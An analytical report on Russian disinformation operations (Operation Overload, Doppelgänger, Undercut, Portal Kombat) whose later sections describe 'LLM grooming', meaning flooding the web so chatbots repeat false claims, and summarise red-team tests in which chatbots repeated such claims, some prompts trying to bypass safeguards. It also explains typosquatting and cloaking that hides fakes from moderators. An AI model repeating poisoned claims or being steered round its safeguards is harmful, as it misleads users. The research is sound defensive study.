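ISD and the EEAS roughly agree on when the operation changed targets. ISD found that it barely mentioned Moldova from January to March but devoted more than a quarter of its posts to the country from April to June. The EEAS also dates the focus on Moldova to April. The EEAS saw little activity against Armenia before July, so ISD's samples ended too early to capture much of it. After the Moldovan election in September, the operation mostly targeted Armenia.

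Ukraine's share of the videos fell as nearly half were about Moldova and Armenia, but total output grew significantly, so the number of videos about Ukraine did not necessarily fall. The EEAS doesn't give that number. In ISD's second sample, Ukraine and Moldova together accounted for nearly half of the posts, which leaves slightly less than a quarter for Ukraine.

As in the EEAS's incident count, sorting videos by country hides some of the content about Ukraine. The EEAS lists anti-Ukrainian rhetoric first among the four themes that the operators adapt for every country. The others are election interference, security threats and attacks on leaders. In ISD's first sample, nearly a third of the content was meant to weaken NATO countries' support for Ukraine.

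The operation may have continued after the period the EEAS covers. ThreatCluster's *Overload* (2026), an automated digest of security news, listed reports in August 2026 that Matryoshka was targeting German elections due the following month. The digest is weak evidence, and it gives no figures for videos or views.

### One video with 4.2 million views

In early 2025 the operators posted a video falsely claiming that USAID had paid for celebrities to travel to Ukraine. A well-known conspiracy account shared it, other prominent accounts followed, and the video reached more than 4.2 million views on X. It helped that the American government was dismantling USAID at the time and USAID's critics were looking for examples of waste.

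It was the only one of the 135 items in ISD's first sample to attract substantial attention from real users. The American election videos that DFRLab examined each had fewer than 7,000 views at the time. One had 291 likes but no replies or reposts, which would be unusual if people had really enjoyed it.

ISD found no notable organic engagement in its second sample. One TikTok account that posed as a Euronews journalist's had nearly 300,000 views, but some of the operation's TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which suggests inflated numbers. ISD could only check posts that were still online. By then, X had removed 73% of its posts in the sample, and TikTok and Bluesky had each removed over 90% of theirs, so the assessment may have missed videos that did well before they were removed.

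The USAID video is an exception to the EEAS's statement that only Storm-1516 can generate organic engagement. One success in 135 attempts is a poor rate, so the general judgement still holds. But the operators can tolerate many failures if each video takes little to make, and they only needed one influential user to find the claim useful, rather than to persuade millions of people themselves.

### Whether debunking helps the operation

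One possible purpose of the emails to fact-checkers is to waste the time of people who would otherwise investigate something more important. Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, posted about receiving emails with supposed news from Moldova. Bellingcat was also one of the three organisations the operators impersonated most often in their posts about that country. The operators also tag researchers and news outlets in posts on X.

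The other possible purpose is publicity. If a newspaper reproduces a fake to refute it, the fake reaches the newspaper's readers, who are real people and far more numerous than a seeder account's followers. CheckFirst counted 250 fact-checks that mentioned the operation's early fakes, which Recorded Future considered a moderate success for the operators. The count doesn't measure how many readers first heard a claim from fact-checkers, or whether any of those readers believed it.

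ISD concluded in July 2025 that researchers should publish on Overload only when a fake gains notable organic engagement, the operators change their tactics, or a large dataset reveals patterns that help others detect the content. ISD argues that regular coverage of an operation with little reach makes the operation look more powerful and reduces trust in everything people see online. CheckFirst and Reset Tech are also wary of stories about isolated fakes, but they focus more on how journalists cover them and want each story to explain the campaign behind the fake.

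Exposing the videos is also useful because the people and organisations whose voices and logos the operators steal need to know, and ISD wants them notified. The EEAS argues more generally that exposure makes an operation more politically damaging for those behind it and its content less effective, but accepts that exposure alone does not stop operations.

Waiting for a fake to spread before refuting it also has a drawback. The USAID video already had millions of views by the time it was clearly popular. But nobody could have known in advance that this video would spread, and refuting all 135 items would have publicised 134 that hardly anyone had seen.

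Reporting fakes to the platforms avoids part of this problem, because a platform can delete a video without drawing attention to it. X had removed only about 20% of the posts in ISD's first sample, and CheckFirst and Reset Tech accused it of failing to act against clearly illegal content, at the risk of breaching the EU's Digital Services Act. The later figure was 73%. ISD doesn't know whether X had begun to investigate the operation more actively or the bots had become so predictable that its automatic systems caught them.

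## Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency's other operations

Investigators know that the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company, runs Doppelgänger, but they have not established who runs Operation Overload. Journalists have twice obtained the SDA's internal files. Since 2022, the company has used Doppelgänger to publish false articles on copies of real news websites. It also runs a group of invented news outlets, which the EEAS calls Media Brands, and Operation Undercut, which posts short videos, many with AI narration. Much of the content in all three SDA operations attacks Western aid to Ukraine.

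### A contractor for the presidential administration

The agency's best-documented client is Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that serves President Vladimir Putin. American court documents name Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of the administration, as the leader of the effort, according to the Warsaw research centre OSW. The agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 of the administration's meetings between April 2022 and April 2023.

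Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) describes how the work is divided. SDA deals with the client, monitors Western media, plans and produces the content, spreads it and measures the response. Struktura probably created the look-alike domains, and ANO Dialog probably created the invented outlets. Using contractors makes it easier for a government to deny involvement, but contractors report on their own success and have a financial interest in exaggerating it.

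The first leak contained thousands of files from the agency's servers. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that the staff included "ideologists", eight commentators and a bot farm operator. In an internal video, Gambashidze said that 24 people monitored more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day, according to Euromaidan Press.

The agency worked to quotas. One project aimed at Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. The agency gave commentators characters to play, such as a 38-year-old German woman who wants her country to stop spending money on Ukraine and return to cheap Russian energy. The American and Polish versions of this character were also 38-year-old women. These instructions would work equally well as prompts for a language model, but this doesn't prove that the commentators used one.

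A "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers" lists 73 fabrications, some about a Russian Il-76 plane that crashed near Belgorod in January 2024. Russia claimed that Ukraine had shot it down with 65 Ukrainian prisoners of war on board, and the Social Design Agency forged Ukrainian documents and quotations to suggest that Kyiv was hiding this.

Other plans targeted Ukrainians directly. One divided Ukraine into 20 regions and called for 50,000 comments a month. The files also suggest that the agency helped run Viktor Medvedchuk's "Another Ukraine" project, which was meant to present him as a campaigner for peace. The agency also planned to set Russian speakers in Latvia against Ukrainian refugees, according to Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty*.

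The agency claimed that its bots had produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day, or 35,000 for each of the eight commentators. If the comments existed, automated accounts must have posted nearly all of them.

Its measures of success were even less informative. The agency would consider its German project successful if the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) reached 20% in the polls, or if 55% of Germans were unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory in the war. Polls move for many reasons, so the agency could take credit for changes it had not caused. After the 2024 European Parliament elections, it claimed a "serious success" because the far right had gained seats. But the same document warned that far-right politicians can also support Ukraine, citing Italy's Giorgia Meloni.

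### How a fake Ukrainian news site works

The EEAS found that Doppelgänger targeted Ukrainians through newly created domains, including obozrevatel.st and unian.st. These addresses combine the names of two real Ukrainian news outlets, Obozrevatel and UNIAN, with ".st", the internet ending for São Tomé and Príncipe. Registering such addresses is called typosquatting. It relies on people overlooking a small difference and does not require hacking the real website.

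The operators then copy the outlet's design, including its logo, fonts and menus, and insert their own article. The copied menus often link back to the real site, so a reader who clicks on another story finds genuine news. A false article about the army or the EU looks more credible there than it would on an unknown website.

On social media, the operators usually post links to throwaway domains, because a platform could block the fake site's own address. Recorded Future describes two stages of such domains, which redirect the reader's browser to the fake article. If the platform blocks the first domain, the operators can replace it and keep the same fake site. They manage this traffic with Keitaro, a commercial tool for online advertising. Such software can sort visitors by country or device, so a reader in Kyiv could see the article while a moderator in California sees a harmless page.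 Keitaro also lets the operators measure how many people follow the links.

Finally, bots post the links, often as replies to other people's posts. Cardiff University's *Little Grey Men* describes very large numbers of disposable accounts that are created in batches and exploit major news stories and trending hashtags. DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) also mentions networks on Telegram, which would be a more natural way to reach Ukrainians. The EEAS doesn't say which route the operators used for the two Ukrainian imitations, and it gives no example articles or readership figures for them.

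The operators use the same method against aid to Ukraine. The EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation reproduce an imitation of Der Spiegel claiming that the German government would rather spend money on Ukraine than on Germany. In an imitation of Le Point, the operators accuse the French government of covering up corruption in Ukraine. Both magazines are known for criticising their governments, so the accusations don't look out of place.

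None of these steps requires AI. The operators could copy websites in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the agency employed cartoonists to draw its pictures. The best public evidence of AI use is OpenAI's finding in May 2024 that people linked to the operation had used ChatGPT to write and translate comments. This made the comments easier to produce, but the deception still depended mostly on web addresses and redirects.

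### The Media Brands and their 15 articles a week

The Media Brands are about five websites with invented names, aimed at readers in Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Turkey, the United States, the Middle East and North Africa. The most productive is RRN, formerly Reliable Recent News. It changed its name for the second time in December 2025, to Researchers and Reporters Network, but kept the address rrn.com.tr. Invented outlets lack the reputation of a real newspaper, but they can keep the same address for years because no newspaper can complain that they stole its logo.

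The EEAS estimates that these sites published an average of 15 articles a week in 2025. Many were AI-generated, and people affiliated with MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats, wrote others. The sites also carried video interviews with supposed experts. Some of the content was about Ukraine's accession to the EU, while other articles attacked the leaders of Moldova and Armenia, although the sites' readers could not vote in either country.

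The EEAS does not explain how it recognised the AI-generated articles. Elsewhere, its report notes that AI texts from such operations follow nearly identical templates in every language, and the EEAS may have identified the articles this way. Human translators working from one original could produce a similar pattern, so it is weaker evidence of AI use than the prompts left by mistake on the Chinese Falsos Amigos sites.

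Fifteen articles a week is also few enough for one or two writers to produce without AI, so the EEAS's description of the Media Brands as preferring quantity to quality seems odd. AI probably saves the agency some wages and translation costs, but it has not turned these sites into a mass operation. The EEAS found slight organic engagement on very rare occasions and judged the overwhelming majority of interactions to be artificial.

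### Operation Undercut and its AI narrators

In Operation Undercut, the agency's accounts have uploaded videos and images directly to social media since at least December 2023, without using websites. They add hashtags popular in the target country. Recorded Future found more than 500 accounts. In a sample of 400, it counted 1,190 videos based on 233 scripts, an average of about five videos per script.

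Many of the videos have AI-generated narration, in languages that include English, German, French, Polish and Turkish. According to the Odessa Journal, the researchers ran clips through a public detector from ElevenLabs, which recognises speech made with the company's own voice software, and found a match. This is fairly direct evidence that the matching clips were made with ElevenLabs software. Recorded Future thinks the operators probably used other companies' voice software too, but did not identify it.

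The AI voices also spoke several languages without a foreign accent, whereas human narrators in the English videos typically had a Russian one. The visuals were less polished. In one video questioning the value of American Abrams tanks, the operators had recorded a YouTube clip from a screen and left in an advertisement and the recording software's controls.

Most of Undercut's still images need no AI. The operators take a screenshot of a real article, add the outlet's logo and highlight a quotation out of context so that it seems to criticise Ukraine. In French and German videos, they often alleged corruption, accusing at least thirteen Ukrainian officials of using foreign aid and public money to buy villas in Europe and the Caribbean.

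In content for Poles, the operators used the wartime massacres of Poles in Volhynia and Eastern Galicia to claim that Ukrainians do not respect the victims or their memory, and are therefore hostile to Poland. The massacres happened and are still a source of dispute between the two countries, so fact-checkers can't dismiss the subject as invented. The posts are manipulative because they blame today's refugees for what nationalists did eighty years ago and hide that a Russian contractor is behind them. Other Polish posts accused Ukraine of embezzling EU money. For Germans, the operators made AI-generated videos claiming that aid to Ukraine fuelled corruption there and in Germany while Berlin ignored its own citizens' financial problems.

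Recorded Future attributes Undercut to SDA with near certainty. Its best evidence is a set of cartoons with the same caricatures and fonts as drawings in the leaked files. The accounts also did not post on Orthodox Christmas or on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. Recorded Future adds that the accounts posted during Russian office hours, but most posts appeared between 9:00 and 19:00 GMT, which is noon to 22:00 in Moscow. Those hours fit a Western European audience's day better than a Russian working day.

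The EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation mention that Undercut has been attributed to SDA, yet they list it among the unattributed channels, so the label "unattributed" does not always mean that nobody knows who is responsible.

### Doppelgänger in 2025

The EEAS describes Doppelgänger's activity in 2025 as "quite stable, if not slightly decreasing". The operators used fewer look-alike domains than before and did not publish more after major events. They kept posting on X but seem to have stopped on Meta's platforms. Meanwhile, Storm-1516 nearly doubled its output and Operation Overload also grew considerably.

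The main expansion the EEAS mentions is to Hebrew-speaking audiences. Even this was probably not new, because Recorded Future had listed Hebrew among Doppelgänger's languages in November 2024.

The posts had high view counts but hardly any genuine engagement. Bots that repost a link raise its count even if nobody reads the article. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* concludes that AI has made operations such as Doppelgänger and Undercut faster and larger, but that their content remains low-quality.

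Doppelgänger and the Media Brands form a largely isolated cluster on the EEAS's map of channels. Their channels did not appear in the same incidents as those of other manipulation sets. Undercut was slightly less isolated in 2024, when its accounts reposted some Storm-1516 content, including an article claiming that Zelensky had bought an Italian villa. Recorded Future could not tell whether the two teams had coordinated or the Social Design Agency had seen an opportunity.

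A second leak, which journalists published in May 2026, suggests that the people behind these operations are more closely connected than their separate channels imply. It includes screenshots from a chat platform used by staff of both the agency and the presidential administration. One file tracks the spread of a false story that Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper, and RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the agency to that campaign. The blog gnidaproject goes further in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, arguing that there are signs the administration coordinates with Storm-1516.

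This is suggestive, but many of the leaked files have no clear author, and whoever wrote a report on a successful story didn't necessarily create it. The EEAS's map doesn't resolve the question either, because two teams with the same client could easily use separate accounts.

### Whether sanctions, seizures and removals explain the decline

The EU and the United States had both sanctioned the agency by September 2024, but the second leak shows that it kept operating throughout 2025 and made plans for 2026. A freeze on assets in Europe does little harm to a company whose client pays it in Russia. Sanctions could make Western hosting, advertising and software harder to buy, which might have contributed to the smaller number of domains, but no public evidence shows this. In May 2026, Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for the agency, including writers, translators and video makers. This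 could make recruitment harder, but it came too late to affect the 2025 figures.

The domain seizures fit the timing better, since the US Department of Justice seized 32 Doppelgänger domains on 4 September 2024 and the EEAS saw fewer look-alike domains in 2025. But the operation itself continued, and DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) found it active on X between December 2024 and February 2025.

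War on Fakes, by contrast, lost much of its foreign audience when it lost its English domain. It had built up one recognisable address, whereas Doppelgänger's operators expect to lose their domains. American authorities can also seize a ".com" address fairly easily because an American company runs the registry. They have no such control over ".st", although there is no evidence that the operators chose it for this reason.

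Platform removals most likely explain the change on Meta. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the agency used Meta's advertising system to spread propaganda. Advertisers need accounts and a means of payment, which gives a platform more to check than a free reply on X does. However, the EEAS does not say why the posts stopped, and the operators may have decided that the advertisements were not worth the money.

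These measures can't explain why the agency started Undercut, because it began at least nine months before the September 2024 domain seizures. Undercut's direct uploads leave no domains to seize, but the agency was already trying them alongside other methods before the seizures.

It may also have moved staff and money to other work. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a file on a September 2025 operation in which men left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. Another plan, which apparently never went ahead, was to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle in the name of "Ukrainian nationalists". The perpetrators were supposed to believe they were working for the charity of Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, in case the police caught them.

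Doppelgänger's reduced size is poor evidence that the Social Design Agency has shrunk, because the agency's projects for 2026 include an anonymous think tank, AI-made news videos for France and imitation reference sites. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* reports that such sites are meant to influence search engines and AI systems.

*Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review of research for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found limited evidence that such countermeasures reduce the spread of content in the short term and burden those who produce it. Whether they deter future operations remains uncertain. Consistent with this assessment, Doppelgänger lost domains and apparently its presence on Meta, but its operators carried on elsewhere.

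### Who the agency needs to convince

In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), at Lund University in Sweden, studied more than 3,000 of the leaked documents. They concluded that others had overestimated Doppelgänger's impact, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended because the agency used them to strengthen its own position. On this view, the agency's most important audience is the officials who pay it.

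Gambashidze's internal video supports this. He wears a jacket with the words "Russian Ideological Troops" and mentions that French intelligence exposed Doppelgänger. The video was probably meant for potential clients in the Russian government, so he was using the exposure as an advertisement. The report on the pigs' heads likewise ends with a long list of news articles about them. After vandals blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars in Germany and left stickers that seemed to implicate the Green Party, a participant in the leaked chats proudly sent the administration a link to Deutsche Welle's coverage.

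The agency also claims successes that outsiders can't easily check. FinChannel reports that it took credit for a meme mocking Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and users reshared 86,000 times. An internal report lists 86 million views for the Burj Khalifa story. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, a translation of the agency's plans, warns that nobody has independently verified the figures in those plans.

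This could explain why Doppelgänger continued for years with so few real readers. Inflated view counts don't change German opinion, but they are useful in a report to Moscow. If so, anyone who publishes the agency's numbers without checking them, or calls a minor campaign a grave threat, helps it win its next contract.

But the officials monitored the agency and were not simply being fooled. Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the presidential administration, followed individual projects and handled funding questions. After the first leak, she demanded to know why Gambashidze's staff had taken notes at closed meetings, and a colleague later updated her on how often he came to the office. According to one message in the chats, visible influence campaigns also help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower". A client with that aim may be satisfied with headlines about Russian interference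 even if the fake articles persuade nobody.

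## Portal Kombat: mass republishing and its effect on chatbots

Portal Kombat may already be influencing AI systems, as the Social Design Agency hoped to do with its imitation reference sites. A company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network, whose websites automatically copy and translate articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram. Few people read the sites, but chatbots have cited them, and the EEAS suspects that the operators want this.

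The network is also called Pravda, the Russian word for "truth", which appears in many of its web addresses. It is separate from Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site with a different owner.

### How the network publishes 10,000 articles a day

VIGINUM exposed the Portal Kombat network in February 2024. The operators use software to collect existing material, translate it and publish it on sites for particular countries, regions or subjects, such as NATO or Donald Trump. They don't write articles themselves. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the five main sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, and the translations covered more than 80 languages.

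The EEAS estimates that the network published about 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites in 2025. Its operators registered 26 new sites at the very end of 2024, including ones for the Basque Country, the Balkans and Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia and Herzegovina.

On 3 February 2026, twenty of the sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Zelensky had phoned the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, and described the situation at the front as "catastrophic". The story, which appeared in eleven languages, cited a short article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place.

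Estimates of the network's size vary. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) lists 150 sites, about 40 of which are Russian-language sites for places in Ukraine. Without those, about 110 remain, close to the EEAS figure. Euronews (2026) reports that NewsGuard had counted 370 sites by April 2026, 286 of them active.

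The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, measured 20,273 articles per 48 hours, which also comes to about 10,000 a day. It left out some of the most active sites and considered its figure an underestimate. Pulse Z cites an ISD finding of up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 in 2024. The May figure is a peak, so it is consistent with a lower average for the year.

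These sites have few visitors. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 monthly visitors for the main English-language site and 1,006 for the NATO site, while RT's website gets 14.4 million visits a month. If all 101 sites had about 1,000 monthly visitors each, the network would publish three articles for every visitor. Its Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers.

Such volumes can distort other statistics. Spravdi, a Ukrainian government centre, reported that 63% of the content about Ukraine produced outside the country comes from Russian information operation channels, including this network. These channels' share of what people read could be far smaller.

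### ZOV, the network for Ukrainian readers

Inside Ukraine, the same operation uses the name ZOV, which means "call" in Russian and is made up of letters that Russian troops paint on their vehicles. The EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation published the centre's map of the network, which consists of 68 websites, 40 Telegram channels and 40 pages on the Russian social network VKontakte. These outlets pose as local news sources for 23 regions and 17 large cities, under names such as ZOV Kharkiv and ZOV Odesa.

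Ukraine banned access to VKontakte in 2017, so the VKontakte pages probably reach few people in government-held areas. In the occupied territories, Russian websites and channels circulate freely while the authorities block Ukrainian media. ZOV sites may have more readers there, but the joint report gives no audience figures.

Three pieces of evidence link ZOV to Portal Kombat. The web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko is associated with both, they share technical infrastructure, and the ZOV sites existed before the operators registered domains for the rest of the world. The joint report relies on open-source research for the shared infrastructure and omits the technical details. However, NewsGuard also treats Russian-language sites for Kyiv, Kherson and Donetsk as part of the Pravda network. The evidence that one operator runs both is fairly strong, but it does not show who pays for them.

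### How a false claim can enter a chatbot's answer

The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network was probably meant to influence AI models. It used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reproduce a particular view. The text could affect a model during training or when a chatbot searches the web.

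One of the network's claims was that Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. This was false because the app had never been available in Ukraine.

To influence training, the operators need an AI developer's crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, to collect articles containing the claim. The developer filters these pages, splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and trains the model to predict the next token. If enough pages link Zelensky to a ban on Truth Social, the model becomes more likely to produce that claim without citing a source. Repetition helps the operators, but developers try to remove duplicates and spam, which make up much of what the network publishes.

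Influencing a web search takes fewer articles. When a user asks about the ban, the chatbot's software queries a search engine and adds the text of a few of the resulting pages to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. One article is enough if it ranks highly, and it can affect answers on the day it appears. VIGINUM found that the operators use search engine optimisation, designing pages to rank higher in search results.

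NewsGuard explains grooming largely in terms of tokens and training data, but its examples suggest that chatbots found the articles through web search. In its March 2025 report, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. No developer could have trained a model on that article and released it in the few weeks before the report came out. Measuring the effect on training would require comparing models trained with and without the network's articles, and none of the published tests described below does this.

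A developer can immediately exclude a website from a chatbot's searches, but it is much harder to remove a claim that the model learned in training.

### Why the EEAS only says "suspected"

In its chapter on AI, the EEAS says that Portal Kombat "is suspected of" LLM grooming, but the foreword by Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, presents grooming by unnamed operators as fact. EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's database project, also states that the Kremlin interferes to shape chatbots' answers. In June 2026, however, the EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation wrote that the effect of mass-produced content on language models still needed systematic assessment.

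The lack of readers is the main reason for suspicion, since somebody pays to publish millions of articles that people don't open. But there are other possible reasons to publish them. Google does not show the RT and Sputnik websites in its EU search results, according to DFRLab, so copies at unfamiliar addresses can reach people who would not otherwise find the material. Search engine optimisation also attracts human readers. A contractor may also want a large number to show a client, as the Social Design Agency did with its bot comments.

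The network's age also counts against the idea that the operators built it for this purpose. They launched it in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They could have adopted this purpose later, as chatbots became popular.

At a round table in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, who maintains websites for Storm-1516, said that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow. It does not establish what Portal Kombat's operators intend, because NewsGuard does not present him as one of them.

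Internal documents, such as a progress report in which the operators count chatbot citations, would be better evidence. The Social Design Agency's leaked plans are this kind of evidence, but they concern a different company. Investigators could also look for pages that the sites show only to AI crawlers, or for articles worded to match questions people ask chatbots. AI companies might be able to see whether the operators regularly test chatbots and then change their articles.

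### What NewsGuard found in 2025

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts wrote three prompts for each claim. They asked about the claim neutrally in the first, asked for details as if it were true in the second, and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation in the third, sometimes including instructions for getting around its safeguards.

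Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim about Truth Social as fact. One cited three Pravda articles and said the ban was reportedly a reaction to posts criticising Zelensky. Four chatbots also presented as true a Storm-1516 story that fighters from Ukraine's Azov unit had burned an effigy of Trump.

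The network may not have caused all of these false answers. The published percentage corresponds to 151 of the 450 answers, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article with a false claim, and some of those 56 refuted the claim. At least 95 false answers contained no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains part of the gap. But the network copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims on other sites.

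### The "data void" explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure questions. They ran their own test on 22 April 2025, putting 13 questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2).

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, including "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Three concerned widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about a Russian missile killing NATO generals in Sumy. The researchers put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

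The false claim was supported in 21 answers (5%). A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four used such a site to support the claim. Of the 34 answers, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were to the obscure ones. None of the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject has to use whatever it finds. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

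These results are good evidence that obscure subjects carry the most risk, but they don't rule out grooming. An invented event always begins in a data void, because reliable outlets have no reason to report something that did not happen. Operators fill that void when they publish the story on dozens of sites before fact-checkers notice it. Lawfare similarly describes AI systems picking up Storm-1516's stories after they have spread widely on fringe websites.

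Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but consider this unlikely for Portal Kombat because its operators translate everything, including stories that Western media cover well. If they wanted to exploit voids, they would presumably concentrate on obscure subjects. But automated copying costs so little that they don't need to choose, and they cover obscure subjects along with everything else.

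If data voids are the cause, chatbots should do better once fact-checkers have written about a claim. In November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the Truth Social and Azov claims false and linked to fact-checks. This fits the explanation, but the retest included only two questions, and the developers may have changed their systems in the meantime.

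### Later tests and what they measured

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test by ISD that used ordinary subjects instead of particular false claims. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. ISD concluded that outsiders have too little data to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

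NewsGuard tested Le Chat again in April 2026. According to Euronews, the chatbot repeated falsehoods 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. NewsGuard considers the Pravda network the likely reason. However, the falsehoods also concerned Iran and China, and a high error rate alone is not enough to establish where a chatbot got its information.

In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covered researchers' findings that chatbots were citing propaganda from a sanctioned outlet. Reporters Without Borders then asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. Poukhli's *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that three provided full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.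 The Insider names the three in its headline, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Users who ask for RT know what they are getting, so this test measures compliance with sanctions more than deception.

| Test | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims in three styles, ten chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% of 450 answers |
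| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, four chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages, four chatbots | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% of 300 answers |
| NewsGuard, April 2026 | False claims in English and French, Le Chat | Repeating the claim | 50% and 56.6% |
| Reporters Without Borders, 2026 | Requests for sanctioned media, six chatbots | Full summaries with links and quotations | Three of six chatbots |

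### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the disagreement between the first two tests comes from scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The results are much closer for links to Pravda sites, which appeared in about 12% of answers in NewsGuard's test and 8% in Alyukov and colleagues' test. In ISD's test, which covered broader subjects, the share was below 1%.

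The wording of a question also affects a chatbot's answer. A user who asks "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" presupposes the ban instead of asking whether it happened. ISD found Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers when it demanded support for a pro-Russian view. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation, so its overall rate probably exaggerates the risk to someone who asks neutrally.

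In ISD's test, citations of Russian state sources also varied by subject. They appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukrainian military recruitment and were fewest in answers about refugees.

The evidence on language is mixed. ISD found such sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German, a small difference. But a January 2026 study by the Policy Genome project found that the language of a question affects how likely the answer is to contain propaganda (Euronews, 2026). Both findings can be correct, because the Policy Genome study included Russian chatbots, while ISD tested only Western European languages.

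A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary by chance. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated a question, Gemini's answers differed on whether the claim was true in 17% of comparisons, against 3–4% for the other chatbots. A tester who asks only once may therefore get an unusual answer. Developers have also updated their chatbots since 2025, so the older rates are weak evidence of how current ones behave.

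### Wikipedia and visits from chatbots

Wikipedia gives the network another way into training data and search results. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors steadily cited Pravda sites. A footnote can make a claim from a sanctioned Russian outlet look properly sourced, and AI developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. The contributors did not necessarily work for the network, since anyone looking for a source could have found its articles through a search engine.

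DFRLab also found content from Pravda sites in answers by ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers did not mention the network's links to Russia, even though their source lists included reports documenting those links.

Chatbots also send some people to the sites. According to Espreso, Claude accounted for close to 10% of the visitors who reached the News Pravda site through links on other websites. The network has few visitors, so this is probably a small number of people. The figure also excludes everyone who read a chatbot's answer without clicking on the source.

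### Tigerweb and the EU sanctions

VIGINUM identified Tigerweb, a company Shevchenko owns, as the network's administrator. He was born in Crimea and previously worked for a company that built websites for the peninsula's Russian-backed government.

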